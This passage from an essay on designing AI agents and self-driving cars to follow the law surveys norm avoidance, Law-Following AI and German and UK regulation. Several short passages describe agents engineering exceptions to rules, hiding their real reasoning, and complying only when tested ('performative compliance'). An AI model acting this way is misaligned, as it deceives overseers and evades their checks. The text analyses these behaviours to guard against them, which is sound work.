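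Deliberation also takes time. Tummala and Inclezan's planner took about 4 to 19 seconds to solve each problem in a city with 14 locations and no other cars. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 56 metres in 4 seconds and more than 250 metres in 19. The planner was choosing whole routes, which a car could do before setting off, and judging a single manoeuvre should be quicker. But planning time rose sharply when the planner had more speeds to choose from.

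A more troubling problem is that an agent may arrange for an exception to apply. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so they would be allowed outside. In a version of Pac-Man from earlier research, the player may not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when next to an orange one. Because eating ghosts also earns points, an agent that maximises its points within the rules has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. Similarly, a car that may use the motorway shoulder only in an emergency could let its battery run flat to create one.

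Alcaraz proposes a test of responsibility for such cases. Let D(a) be the estimated chance that action a will lead to an exception. An agent that does a is responsible for the exception if some other available action b has D(b) < D(a). One version of the learning agent then ranks its aims in this order:

1. as few violations as possible
2. as few departures as possible from norms that the agent itself has caused to be set aside
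3. as much reward as possible

Florida law has a comparable safeguard, since a defendant who intentionally caused the emergency cannot use the necessity defence. Checking only whether the agent made an exception more likely is crude, because an ambulance crew also does this when it agrees to collect a patient. Alcaraz therefore also asks whether the agent could have reached its goal lawfully without triggering the exception.

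People may not be able to tell when an agent has reasoned its way out of a duty. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that a capable model may omit or rephrase steps in its written reasoning, hiding the real basis for its actions. If people cannot rely on an agent's account of its reasoning, they have to judge it by how it behaves in tests, as they would a trained self-driving car.

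MacCormick's point applies even to an agent that always judges correctly. An autonomous car may correctly determine that it has good reason to go first at a junction, but the driver coming from the right does not know that and expects it to give way. The point has less force for agents that don't have to coordinate with strangers at speed. A program that decides whether to pay an invoice, for example, can take an hour and explain its decision.

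### Deliberating beforehand, listing exceptions or asking a person

Designers can also do the deliberating themselves and build the car to conform to the results. Prakken's idea of driving standards agreed between manufacturers and government comes close to this. It might seem that such a car makes formalised law unnecessary, since it does no legal reasoning. Prakken argues that even a regimented car needs it:

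1. Designers have to link each behaviour to the law, so that they can show it is lawful and update it when the law changes.
2. They usually cannot link it to a single article, because another article may override that one.
3. So they have to work out which articles prevail.
4. To do this reliably, they need a formal statement of the law.

For example, Article 14 of the Dutch traffic regulations forbids drivers to block a junction, but a police officer's order to stop there prevails. A car designed never to stop in a junction would therefore disobey the officer.

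The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is less certain, because a careful lawyer might be able to work through a code as small as the Dutch one by hand. Still, Prakken's own hand-compiled example left out the case where an officer orders cars into the rightmost lane, and a real car has many more behaviours to check. Legislators could also search a formal version for conflicts that no priority rule resolves. Prakken thinks this will matter more once machines are on the road, because they need more precise instructions than people do.

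The same argument applies to training. Alcaraz's taxi no longer uses the competing arguments once it has learned from them, but engineers had to write them down first. After an accident, investigators can reconnect the program to find out which norms applied and how the taxi should have behaved. This may also hint at why it behaved differently.

A designer who wants some flexibility on the road can give the agent a closed list of exceptions and let it depart from a rule only in those cases. The list can exclude situations the agent itself caused. Alcaraz also lets a human operator switch individual norms on or off. An attacker who gained access could do the same, so Alcaraz suggests putting the most sensitive norms in a protected set that nobody can change while the agent is running.

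The agent can also refuse to act and ask a person, which works well if refusing is safe. A purchasing program can leave an order unsent until a lawyer has looked at it. A car in the middle of a junction has no such safe option, because stopping there may be dangerous and unlawful. Its designers have to decide beforehand where it should go while it waits for an answer.

### Law-following AI

The most prominent recent proposal is *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which concerns software agents that can do a person's work on a computer. They want these agents to refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones, and they call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". Their main concern is government, where they want agents to comply rigorously with core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

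Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) give reasons for designing AI agents to follow the law. Fines and lawsuits are a weak check on officials, who often have legal immunity, and fear of prison or disgrace does not restrain an AI agent that simply does what its user intends. The proceedings also argue that agents should follow the law rather than a set of moral principles, because legislatures enact laws democratically, the sources of law are written down, legal prohibitions tend to be more precise than moral ones, and courts can settle disagreements about what the law requires.

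O'Keefe and colleagues propose that an agent may not break the law but must work out for itself what the law requires. They reject the older idea of coding a few legal rules into a system before its release. They expect future agents to find the relevant laws, keep up with changes and consult lawyers in hard cases, because language models can already read statutes.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how the agent should decide what the law is. If it relies on its own judgement, it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict how a court would decide, which would tie it to an existing authority, but many rules that bind a government never come before a court. An agent might also predict that it would win by bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues want limits on the agent's predictions similar to those on American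 federal courts, which sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would rule. A federal judge is not allowed to base that prediction on the fact that a state judge is easily bribed.

In a critique of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado asks whether the agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. Suppose a statute forbids an agency to keep personal data for more than 30 days. An agent that follows the letter could delete the data on day 30 and collect it again on day 31. To see what is wrong with this, the agent has to consider the statute's purpose. Hernandez Delgado argues that this takes moral and social judgement. The proposal would then depend on value alignment, the attempt to give AI systems good values, which it was meant to avoid.

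This difficulty is real, but the choice is less stark. An argument from purpose needs a legal source for the purpose, so an agent limited to purposes found in statutes and judgments has less freedom than one told to do good. It would still have some freedom, because legal sources often support more than one purpose, as the hunting cases show.

Hernandez Delgado's other objection is harder to answer. Capable models can recognise when somebody is testing them, so an agent might obey the law in tests and break it once supervision weakens. Hernandez Delgado calls this "performative compliance" and recommends testing whether an agent's behaviour changes between contexts and monitoring it after release.

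The legal side of the proposal looks easier. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado points out that Spanish investment funds already have this status. The funds can be sued and fined in their own name, and they need a regulator's approval before they start operating. A regulator could license AI agents in the same way and require a new review after any major retraining.

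### The worry about perfect enforcement

An agent that refuses to do anything unlawful enforces the law perfectly wherever it is in charge, but legislators have usually assumed that enforcement would be imperfect. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who observed that officials adopt some rules because they are simple to write and administer, without expecting full enforcement. A speed limit that a car enforces constantly is stricter in practice than the same limit enforced by occasional police checks.

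Perfect compliance could also slow the development of the law. The legal scholar Bart Custers argues that legal systems need some disobedience to evolve. The German decisions on solid lines suggest how this works. Courts were presumably able to rule that a driver may cross the line to pass a parked vehicle only because some drivers had crossed it and ended up in court.

This worry is less serious if people can still act for themselves. If a software agent refuses to send an email, its user can send it anyway, but a passenger in a car without a steering wheel can't take over the driving. There are also other ways to change a bad rule. For example, a manufacturer whose cars keep getting stuck behind lorries can show the regulator exactly how often it happens, which is better evidence than an occasional court case.

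O'Keefe and colleagues themselves doubt that an agent should avoid every action it predicts may be unlawful, partly because it is often hard to predict how a law will apply. They also worry about a concentration of power, since a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every agent in the country at once. They suggest that a panel of judges randomly chosen from around the country should hear disputes about the law governing these agents.

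### What lawmakers and developers have chosen

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for results without prescribing a design. A self-driving vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A regimented, reasoning or trained car could meet this standard. The Act also tolerates a small risk of infractions.

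German law specifies the vehicle's duties in much more detail. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, the vehicle must obey the traffic rules on its own. If it can continue only by breaking them, it must enter a minimal-risk state, typically by stopping in a safe place, and suggest possible manoeuvres to its human supervisor. If the supervisor then orders a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the vehicle must refuse. The section also settles some trade-offs in advance. When harm is unavoidable, human life has the highest priority, and the vehicle may not choose between people based on their personal characteristics.

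UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, requires an active system to comply with the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. National law therefore determines the content of those rules, including their exceptions.

AI developers answer the question in documents that describe how their models should behave. O'Keefe and colleagues note that leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI instructs its models to comply with applicable laws and to respect the letter and the spirit of the instructions they receive.

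In its constitution for its Claude models (January 2026), Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules because rules cannot anticipate every situation. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to argue a model out of. The constitution also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, which no instruction or argument can override. Tummala and Inclezan's car similarly has a fixed ban on endangering pedestrians and uses a calculation for everything else.

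Under German law, by contrast, a driverless car follows the rules, and a person decides what to do when the rules leave it stuck. This is partly because the tasks differ. People ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, so its developer cannot write a rule for every request. A driverless car in Germany operates in an approved area, under a traffic code written to make road users predictable to one another.
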